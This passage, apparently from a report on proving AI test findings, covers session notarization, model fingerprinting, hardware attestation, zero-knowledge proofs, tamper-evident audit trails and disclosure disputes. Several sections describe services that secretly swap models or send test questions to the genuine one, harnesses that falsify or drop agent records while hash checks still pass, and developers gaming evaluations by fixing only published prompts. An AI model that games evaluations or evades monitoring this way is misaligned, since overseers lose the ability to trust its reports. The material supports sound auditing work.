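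TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports that a 1-kilobyte request with a 2-kilobyte response took 3.6 seconds on a fiber connection and 14.5 seconds on cable. Much of the delay on slow connections came from uploading about 30 megabytes before each session. For 1,000 single-question conversations, the nonprofit would need one to four hours and would upload about 30 gigabytes.

Notarization adds more overhead in longer conversations, because software that uses an API typically resends the whole conversation with every message. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) measured this with several commercial models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first message took 1.16 times as long as an ordinary call, and the 32nd took 1.9 times as long. With GPT-4o, the figures were 1.51 and 3.4. The public notary they tried accepted only 4 kilobytes of uploads per session, so a tester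 with long prompts would need a different one. If the tester is willing to publish the replies in full, TLSNotary (2026) lets the tester hand over the key for them, and their length then stops adding to the overhead.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method. The notary passes encrypted traffic between the tester and the server and records it without being able to read it. Afterward, the tester proves that the recorded traffic matches a genuine handshake, without revealing the session's master secret. In the benchmarks, this took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. But the traffic reaches the server from the notary's internet address instead of the tester's, so a developer could block it or recognize a test. The slower method is therefore better for testers who need to look like ordinary teenagers. With the faster method, an attacker who controlled the network between the notary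 and the server could also substitute a fake server.

With either method, a notary who colludes with the tester can vouch for a session that never happened. A nonprofit that acts as its own notary therefore proves nothing to skeptics. A university could serve as notary, or several organizations could share the role so that no single one could cheat. A newspaper planning to publish the finding could also take part directly, so it would not need to trust a notary.

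Evidence can mislead even when the notary is honest. A tester can reveal a harmful reply and hide the question, which Zhang and colleagues call an attack on context integrity. Testers should therefore reveal the full request along with the reply. Grigor and colleagues' system also doesn't stop someone from presenting an old session as a new one. The notary could prevent this by also signing the time. Because the notary takes part in the session, the signed time would show when the conversation took place, whereas an ordinary timestamp shows only that it took place no later than the stamped time.

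The tester must control the software that makes the connection, so notarization works for an API or a website but would be difficult with a developer's own phone app. The technology is also unfinished. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, shows that the project has not reached version 1.0 and has paused work on supporting TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. DECO's design, however, covers both TLS 1.2 and 1.3.

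### An independent observer

A second team can provide similar evidence without cryptography. Suppose a university lab draws 200 of the nonprofit's 1,000 prompts at random and runs them on the same day from its own accounts. It should find about 12 harmful replies if the nonprofit's rate of 6.2% is right, and about one if the developer's 0.4% is right. If the lab decides beforehand to treat five or more harmful replies as support for the nonprofit's rate, and fewer as support for the developer's, its chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is below 1% whichever rate is right.

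Having a lab run its own test works with phone apps and needs no cooperation from the developer. Readers have to trust the lab, and the lab should score the replies without seeing the nonprofit's scores, so that it doesn't repeat the nonprofit's mistakes. Its results can confirm the rate of harmful replies but not the wording of any particular one. The lab also has to run its test at about the same time as the nonprofit. If the nonprofit recruits it three weeks later, the product may have changed.

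### Hardware attestation

Developers can provide evidence about the software behind a reply by running it in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts. The design aims to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how an outsider can check it:

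1. When the software starts, the processor hashes its code and settings. The result is called a measurement.
2. The outsider sends a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.

Bicakci applies this to AI models that help score grant applications. Each score would come with a signed record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules and the output. A chatbot developer could do the same for replies, with a measurement that covers the model, the hidden instructions and the filters. If the nonprofit's transcripts and the developer's rerun carried the same measurement, the developer could not blame any difference between them on an update to those parts.

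A measurement is only a hash, so somebody still has to inspect the software that was hashed. It also identifies the software only as it was at launch. If a separate system chooses which model answers each message, that system needs a measurement too.

The slowdown can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that protected models lost about 1–3% of their speed on well-configured machines but 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure the system's security or how long attestation takes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips.

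Readers have to trust the chip manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Grigor and colleagues warn that attackers can extract keys from such hardware. This matters more when the developer is the suspect, because it may have the machines in its own building.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of outputs

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. With each reply, the developer supplies a proof that the model with those weights produced the reply from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

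Software makes a proof by turning the model's calculations into equations and showing that it has values that satisfy all of them. This takes far more work than producing the reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the figures that developers of such systems have reported for this work.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
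| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for an input of 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.34–0.47 seconds per token |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 0.69–0.94 seconds per token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 0.019 seconds per token |

The systems ran on different hardware with different security levels, so the figures are not directly comparable. The last figure, which would make proofs practical for ordinary conversations, comes from a company's blog post.

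*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proofs for 1,000 replies would take four and a half days. The paper's method takes milliseconds, because the developer commits to the model's intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the network. Its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

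Outside evaluators can't make these proofs alone because the proofs require the model's weights. The proofs also apply only to the model the developer committed to, so readers still need evidence that the teen app used that model. The developer could also commit to its hidden instructions, which would let readers check whether the instructions had changed without seeing them.

### Which model replied

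A genuine transcript may still leave doubt about which model wrote it, because one product name can cover different models, as OpenAI's October 2025 update and its practice of switching models in the middle of a conversation showed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other changes a provider can make, including further training, storing the weights with less precision, and rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), third parties don't monitor most LLM APIs for such changes because the usual methods are too expensive.

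Researchers who buy access through resellers may not be testing the right company's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and found signs that some had substituted other models. According to Guan's summary of the audit, these services appeared in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints checked failed a test of the model's identity. Researchers who find harm through such a service could blame the wrong developer.

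### Tests of a model's identity

Each model tends to favor certain choices when asked to pick a random number or color. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these tendencies as a fingerprint. They ask a trusted copy of the model five such questions 1,000 times each, then ask the suspect service the same questions 50 times each.

Suppose the trusted copy picks blue 700 times and red 300 times, while the suspect picks blue 20 times and red 30 times. If both had the same habits, we would expect the suspect to pick blue about 34 times, based on the combined results. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts are from their expected values, gives a probability below 1 in 100,000 for a gap this large.

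The researchers then combine the five probabilities, p(1) to p(5), into one:

```
T          = average of tan(π × (0.5 - p(j)))
combined p = 0.5 - arctan(T) / π
```

A very small probability produces a very large tangent, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. The method treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If the color question gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637 and the combined probability is about 0.0005.

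Miao and colleagues tried 240 pairings of 16 models, with one model posing as another. For four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and 250 questions cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In simulations where the service sent half the questions to a substitute, the test estimated that share with a typical error of about 6 percentage points.

The test detects differences in behavior whatever their cause, so it cannot distinguish a new model from a new system prompt. When the same DeepSeek model received an added instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, the test reported a mismatch at least 99% of the time.

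*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a method meant to allow for such harmless differences. The method calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that make all the replies more or less surprising, and counts the replies that still stand out. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. In one setup, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, the method never detected it. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes a few minutes of computing, but it requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public.

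A dishonest service could also recognize unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Some services return log-probabilities along with the text, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that uses these to detect changes as small as a single step of extra training. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) found in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that each model's log-probabilities follow a geometric pattern that is practically infeasible to imitate without that model's weights. A tester who saved the log-probabilities would have evidence of which model replied, but this doesn't work with an app that shows only text.

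For a closed product such as a teen chatbot, the nonprofit has no trusted copy to compare with, but it can compare the product with itself at two different times. On the day of its test, it could ask the five questions several hundred times from ordinary accounts and log the answers, then ask them again in the same way when the developer publishes its rerun. A clear difference would show that something had changed in between. Finding no difference would mean less, because a new filter for conversations about self-harm might not affect which color the chatbot picks.

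### What the gap between 62 and 4 can show

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a developer that cannot reproduce a harmful reply has not refuted it. If a reply appears 10% of the time, ten reruns will miss it about 35% of the time. Rates over many conversations are more stable. The gap between 62 and 4 in the invented case was roughly seven standard errors. That figure comes from pooling the two runs, because if the true rate was the same in both, the best estimate of it is 66 out of 2,000:

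```
pooled rate:     66 / 2,000 = 0.033
standard error:  sqrt(0.033 × 0.967 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0080
difference:      0.062 - 0.004 = 0.058
ratio:           0.058 / 0.0080 = 7.3
```

Four is a small count, so a second check on the result is useful. If each of the 66 harmful replies had been equally likely to come from either run, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 62 to 4 would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

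Both calculations assume the conversations are independent, which may not be true if the chatbot remembers earlier ones. Suppose each run used 50 accounts for 20 conversations each, with a correlation of 0.2 between conversations in the same account. The standard error would then be 2.2 times as large, but the gap would still be 3.3 standard errors, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

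The same numbers would appear if the developer had improved the chatbot, if the nonprofit had invented 58 replies, or if a faulty script had attached replies to the wrong prompts. Other evidence can help tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The product changed between the runs | Attested measurements or fingerprints differ | Attested measurements of the whole system match |
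| The developer's rerun used a safer setup | An outside lab still finds about 6% on the day of the rerun | The lab also finds about 0.4% that day |
| The nonprofit invented replies | A lab found about 0.4% on the day of the original test | A notary or the developer signed the 62 conversations |
| A script mixed up prompts and replies | Notarized requests don't match the transcripts | Notarized requests and replies match the transcripts |

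The nonprofit has to collect some of this evidence during its test, because nobody can notarize a session after it ends. If notarizing all 1,000 conversations is too much work, the notary could pick 200 at random just before they begin. About 12 of those should contain harmful replies. If only one did, compared with 61 of the other 800, readers would have good reason to suspect the conversations that weren't notarized.

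Even without such evidence, the two sides can compare which prompts produced harmful replies. If the nonprofit had invented its results at random, the chance that all four of the developer's harmful replies came from the nonprofit's 62 prompts would be about 1 in 74,000. That overlap would suggest the nonprofit's results reflect how the chatbot behaves. It would not rule out forgery, because a forger could have guessed which prompts were most likely to produce harmful replies.

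### What a preserved snapshot would add

Once a developer retires a version, outsiders can no longer repeat a test on it. The developer could prevent this by keeping a snapshot of the whole system, including the weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing rules and settings for randomness. If it logged a hash of the snapshot while that version was in service, it could not later substitute a safer version without detection.

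An independent lab could then rerun the 1,000 conversations on the snapshot. If the original finding was sound, the new count would fall between about 41 and 83 in 95% of reruns. A result in that range would support the nonprofit's finding and suggest that the developer's count of 4 came from a changed product or a different setup. A result near 4 would cast doubt on the transcripts, if the lab used the same scoring guide and the snapshot was complete.

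The lab would also have to check that the developer had preserved the right version. The hash shows that the snapshot hasn't changed since the developer logged it, but not that teenagers were using that version. If the nonprofit had recorded the chatbot's answers to the five fingerprint questions on the day of its test, the lab could ask the snapshot the same questions and compare the answers.

Replaying whole conversations can be difficult because a tester's second message often depends on the chatbot's first reply. For each of the 62 cases, the lab could instead give the snapshot the recorded conversation up to the harmful reply and generate the next reply 100 times. If 20 of the 100 replies were harmful, the original transcript would be easy to believe. If none were, the original reply could still be genuine but rare, though rarity would be a poor explanation for all 62 cases.

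With access to the weights, the lab could also calculate how unlikely the model was to produce the recorded replies, as in *API-TAIL*. This would probably expose replies written by a person, but it might miss replies that the same model wrote under different hidden instructions.

The lab could run the test on the developer's machines and use hardware attestation to check that the software matched the logged hash. The developer would then not have to hand over its weights.

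## Audit trails kept by developers

The nonprofit in the invented case can log only its own conversations. The developer has server logs, and may also have records of who approved each change to the filters and of any earlier complaints from parents about similar replies. The company accused of causing a harm therefore holds much of the evidence about it.

An audit trail is a chronological record of who did what to a system, kept so that someone can examine it later. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guides call for when AI agents act for people: the agent's identity, the person who authorized it, the data it used and how sensitive they were, the operation, the result of any policy check, and a timestamp. The guides also call for software to write each entry when the event happens. A company that reconstructs its records afterward may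 already know which account of events would benefit it.

### Rules in finance and drug regulation

Auditors of US public companies must document the tests and evidence behind their opinion in working papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, requires them to keep these papers for seven years. Once a firm closes the file on an audit, it may add papers but not remove any, and each addition must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. In 2024 the board voted to shorten the time firms have to close the file after releasing an audit report from 45 days to 14. Anyone who alters records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison.

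The Securities and Exchange Commission used to require broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities, to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022, it amended Rule 17a-4 to let firms use ordinary storage instead if their system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identifies who made each one, and can recreate the original record.

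Drug companies follow a similar rule, Part 11, which the Food and Drug Administration issued in 1997. Their software must record when operators create, change or delete an electronic record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. Inspectors can review and copy the audit trail.

None of these rules makes a firm publish hashes of its records. They rely on inspections, penalties and employees who report misconduct.

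### How KPMG altered its audit papers

In June 2019, the SEC charged the accounting firm KPMG with altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about upcoming inspections. Former employees of the board that oversees auditors, and one who still worked there, had told KPMG which audits the inspectors would examine. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits and revised some of the papers so that inspectors would find fewer faults. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty.

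The scheme came to light in 2017, when a KPMG partner who had received advance word of an inspection reported the leak inside the firm. The documentation rules would probably not have exposed it. The people who revised the papers were authorized to open them, and an addition with a name, a date and a bland reason looks routine. The rules don't require a reason for changes made before a file closes. If KPMG had deposited a hash of each file with an outsider on the day it released the audit report, inspectors could have seen that some files had changed since, but they would still have needed the partner's report to learn why.

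The rules gave the SEC a clear standard to enforce. They also gave inspectors reason to treat a late change as suspicious, which would be harder in an industry where companies may edit their records freely. AI developers could be tempted to alter their logs, as KPMG was with its audit records, if they learned which ones an evaluator or a court would request. Routine timestamping would protect against such changes, as it does for other business records.

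### An audit trail for the life of a model

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a design for a trail that follows a model from its training data to its daily use. In one example, an imaginary bank's chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version was live, which instructions it had, and who had approved it. In many companies, that information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails. The trail would collect it by stage of the model's life.

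| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licenses of the data, filtering, training settings, test results behind the release |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version, supplier, license limits, intended and excluded uses, the responsible owner |
| Adaptation and testing | Versions of datasets and prompts, human feedback, test results, who approved release and on what conditions |
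| Deployment | The live version, its prompts, filters and settings, who can change them or restore an older version |
| Operation | Usage data, recurring checks, complaints, incidents, and the reason for each update |

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters inside the training and serving software create an entry whenever something changes. People use a separate tool to enter their decisions, along with each decision's owner, reasons and scope. They can record an approval, a waiver of a normal safeguard, or a formal statement, for example that the company holds a license for its data. The storage layer puts all the entries in one hash chain. The third layer lets auditors filter the chain by model or deployment, compare two versions, and export the relevant entries. The system can also log those exports to record who looked at what.

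In the invented case, the developer's trail might contain this entry, which uses most of the fields in Ojewale and colleagues' format:

```
event_id:       88213
timestamp:      2026-03-19T09:12:04Z
actor:          teen safety team
event_type:     ServingConfigChanged
deployment_id:  examplechat-teen
details:        self-harm filter, version 14 to 15
prev_hash:      [hash of entry 88212]
curr_hash:      [hash of this entry]
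```

The nonprofit ran its test on March 9 and 10, so this entry could explain much of the gap between 62 and 4 harmful replies. A nearby approval entry might show that the safety team had known about the problem since February.

Companies that won't share their raw logs could publish signed pointers, which give the location of an entry and a few harmless details, such as a model's version and hash. A hospital could then link its own records to those of the company that supplied its model. Regulators or industries could also add rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment entry can appear.

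Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python but did not measure its speed. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events without proving that one caused another, and that a busy system can generate millions of entries. For privacy, they advise companies to log descriptive data or hashes instead of full text. An investigator could use a hash to confirm that the nonprofit's copy of a conversation is exact, but not to recover what the chatbot wrote to a teenager whose phone is lost.

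Ojewale and colleagues also write that replaying the hash chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That claim is too strong for the plain chain in their prototype, which still passes if someone deletes the last 50 entries. They suggest outside timestamps as an optional addition, but a log meant to convince a company's critics needs them or something similar.

### When an entry becomes durable

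A log entry is durable once it would survive a crash. Many systems respond before saving the entry because waiting for a disk is slow. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes an AI agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the hash chain still passes every check because only its newest entries are missing, and nothing shows who authorized the refund.

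Shaw tested Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent may take each action, such as sending an email. It saves each decision before returning it, and returns an error if it can't. In 65 of 70 runs, Shaw deliberately caused a fault such as a crash, a broken network connection or a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision the system had returned. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they reached the disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that users had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

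Shaw also found errors in the other direction. The log held decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer and for 4,548 whose answers arrived after a two-second deadline. An entry showing that an agent had permission to act therefore does not prove that it acted.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much waiting for the disk slows a log. Beshane's system, RuntimeGuard-AI, gives the user a signed receipt showing whether the entry is durable. With four threads, a typical request took 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk and 16 milliseconds with it. Chatbot users wouldn't notice that delay, but throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. A chatbot that handles a billion messages a day averages about 11,600 a second, so it would need at least 48 such logs working in parallel. Saving entries in batches would reduce that number,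 because one disk write can cover many entries.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) focuses on disputes between organizations. Its recorder stores eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which policy checks it went through, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources it used, which code it used, and which other agent requested it. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. Storing these details in structured fields makes it much easier for investigators to find the right record. In one simulated incident, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct one.

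The recorder also publishes a hash on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about 0.23 cents per hash. A developer that published one hash a minute would pay roughly $3.30 a day, however many conversations each hash covered.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a simpler tool that lets a reviewer trace a conclusion back through the model's output to the source documents. Kao's records for regulated industries are all the same size, so an outsider can't guess from an entry's length that it concerns, say, a medical scan.

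| System | What it logs | When an entry is durable | Measured cost | A limit its designers state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw: Oathpost | Decisions on whether an agent may act | Before the system answers | About 45% of the server's time per decision at low load; about 58 decisions a second per customer | Misses actions that bypass the system |
| Beshane: RuntimeGuard-AI | Policy decisions, with hashes of requests | Before or after the answer, as the user chooses | 0.14 or 16 milliseconds | A dishonest signer can keep two histories |
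| Bindschaedler and colleagues: Agent Flight Recorder | Eight fields for each agent action | Not tested; outside hash every 100 events | About 0.05 milliseconds, plus blockchain fees | Misses actions that bypass the recorder |
| Nakrani: AuditWeave | Sources, searches, data changes, model outputs, decisions, sign-offs | Not tested | About 0.02 milliseconds | Whoever controls the storage can rebuild the chain |
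| Kao: fixed-size records | Hashes of events, inputs, outputs and settings | Not tested | About 0.03 milliseconds | Tested only on artificial data |

The designers measured their own systems on different machines, mostly with artificial workloads, so small differences between these overheads mean little. The large difference is between systems that wait for entries to be written to disk and systems that don't. A developer that advertises a fast audit trail should also disclose how many seconds of entries a crash could erase.

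### Events that never enter the log

A developer can keep a valid hash chain and still leave embarrassing conversations out of its log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proved that no check of the developer's own records can rule this out. The proof compares two possible histories that produce the same log. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gave a helpline number in every conversation about suicide last month, and its log shows a number in each one. The log would be identical, down to the last hash and signature, whether it was complete or the developer had left out one conversation without a number. Any method that reads only the log must produce the same result in both cases, so it can never safely confirm the claim.

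Disproving the claim is easier than confirming it, because one authenticated conversation without a helpline number would be enough, however many other conversations were missing. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record that the developer doesn't write and that would reveal any exception. Zhao recommends that companies specify the policy, the period, the necessary records and who writes them before anyone looks at the evidence. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

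Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that such omissions already happen. They studied harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and records what the agent did. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. They made one harness falsify its records 28 times, by dropping a reply or inventing a sentence, and its hash chain still passed verification every time.

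Another harness, SWE-agent, produced incomplete records that looked complete, without dishonesty or any interference from the researchers. When a model requested several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Comparing the records with a second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better than reading them carefully. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The best AI reader noticed about half of the altered records while rarely flagging clean ones, and a human panel noticed 37%.

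For a chatbot, the second writer could be a separate company that hosts the service and counts the messages passing through, or it could be the user. The nonprofit's own log is a second record of 1,000 conversations, so an auditor could check it and the developer's log against each other. If a conversation appears only in the nonprofit's log, the nonprofit may have invented it, or the developer may have lost or deleted it. If it appears only in the developer's log, the nonprofit may have chosen not to report it because the reply was harmless.

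### Sequence numbers, receipts and outside anchors

Beshane's system numbers requests in sequence, stops if it can't save an entry, and won't restart from a log with a gap. This catches entries that disappear after being numbered, but not conversations that never received a number. A dishonest operator could also renumber the log before showing it to anyone.

Receipts make that harder. If the chatbot gives each user a signed receipt with the entry's number and hash, a user whose entry later disappears can prove that the developer once acknowledged it. Suppose a developer deletes 1% of conversations at random and an auditor collects 300 receipts from users. The chance of finding at least one missing entry is 95%:

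```
all 300 entries present:   0.99^300 = 0.05
at least one missing:      1 - 0.05 = 0.95
```

Random checks are much weaker against selective deletion. If the developer removes only the nonprofit's 62 harmful conversations from a log of a million, checking 300 random receipts has about a 2% chance of exposing the deletion. But the nonprofit holds the receipts for those conversations and can use them to expose it. Receipts therefore protect users who keep them but do little for a teenager who doesn't know they exist. They also depend on the developer issuing them, and if it issues a receipt before the entry is durably stored, the entry may be lost while the receipt remains.

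Outside anchoring, which deposits a hash of the log with someone else, leaves the newest entries exposed. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred recent entries had no signed checkpoint yet, so an administrator could have deleted them. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may also deliberately delay anchoring, and that a hash is useless to investigators if the company loses the underlying data. They suggest hardware attestation of the software that passes requests to the agent's tools, which would make it harder to bypass the recorder.

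### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks, support monitoring after the product is on sale, and let the organizations that use a system check how it is working. Article 19 requires the provider, which is usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, such as a bank that uses another company's model. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

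Six months is a short time to keep records that outsiders may need to support a finding. A parent who discovers a disturbing conversation a year after it took place may learn that the company has lawfully deleted its copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require cryptographic tamper evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests questions for companies to ask about Article 12, including whether they would detect an altered or deleted entry and who may read or export the logs. Technical standards may add detail. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

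Regulators can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. The Act gives journalists, researchers and nonprofits no right to see the logs. A tester could still use EU data protection law to request the personal data a company holds about their account, which might include the conversations.

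These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because teenagers use it, so the developer in the invented case might never have to keep these logs.

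### How courts have obtained chat records

Courts can order a company to preserve and hand over records that no outside evaluator could get. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The order came more than 16 months after the newspaper sued, and it could not restore output that had already been deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it had to retain what it had saved.

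The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

If the company picks the relevant conversations, its choice of search terms affects how much harm experts find. With a complete random sample, they can estimate how often a type of reply occurs. One that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about 200 times in 20 million. But the lawyers received these records for a copyright case, under a court order that restricts how the records can be used, so they can't simply pass them to researchers who study teenagers' safety. Removing personal details may also remove the evidence that a user was a teenager.

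*Raine v. OpenAI* is a dispute over one person's conversations with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued in August, in a complaint quoting replies they considered responsible for his death. OpenAI argued in its November answer that the complaint had quoted selectively and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so the judge could read them but the public could not.

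Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous advice on other occasions, and neither side's excerpts are enough for the public to judge the conversations as a whole. The court, however, can compare the family's copy with OpenAI's server records. Where the two match, neither side can easily dispute the wording. A message that appears in only one of them needs an explanation, but there may be an ordinary one, such as a teenager deleting a chat.

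## Confidential evidence and redacted reports

Readers of a published report on an AI system rarely have all the evidence, unlike the judge in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The evaluator, and sometimes the developer, removes whatever they consider private, secret or dangerous before publication.

### Why evaluators withhold evidence

Trade secrets cause the most argument. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer under agreed terms, may see source code, training methods and unreleased models that a rival would like to copy. Some of this information can also be evidence of harm. Suppose a report concludes that a chatbot misses signs of self-harm because its filter reads only the user's latest message. The developer may regard that design as confidential, but readers need to know it to judge the conclusion. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited a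 person with knowledge of past reviews who said that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

Protecting victims' privacy is a simpler reason for confidentiality, and removing names may not be enough. A teenager's chats may mention a school, an illness and the date of a hospital visit. Together, these details could identify the teenager to classmates. A family may agree to show the chats to a researcher but not to the public.

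Some evidence could help an attacker if published. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that full details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would give the public a step-by-step guide to repeating it. The questions and model answers in tests of dangerous knowledge may also explain how to make a weapon. The post advises evaluators to withhold the contents of such test datasets but describe how they built and checked them, perhaps with invented examples.

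Test questions can also lose their value once they are public, because a later model trained on them may do well on them without having improved in general. ISED therefore recommends keeping some questions unpublished, and notes that this share may need to be large because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material. The unpublished questions also provide a comparison. Suppose the nonprofit in the invented case publishes 300 of its 1,000 prompts and repeats the test a year later. If the rate of harmful replies has fallen from 6% to 1% on the published prompts but is still 6% on the others, the developer has probably fixed the model's replies to the published prompts without fixing the broader problem.

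Evaluators can give different readers different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the public. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

### The dispute over publication in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence." In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that embedded staff might take secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

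Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and sign off on reports from new evaluators as they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

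The sources were anonymous and the negotiations were changing quickly, so the report is weak evidence about any final contract. But neither company's answer ruled out prior review, and OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and removing details is less reassuring when the details are the evidence. By contrast, according to one contract that Reuters saw, the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

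Developers may also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay keeps attackers from learning about a weakness while it can still be exploited. It also lets the developer truthfully say that the problem is already fixed when the report appears. If the evaluator logs a hash of the finding on the day it informs the developer, readers can later see how long the fix took.

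### OpenAI's terms with its evaluators

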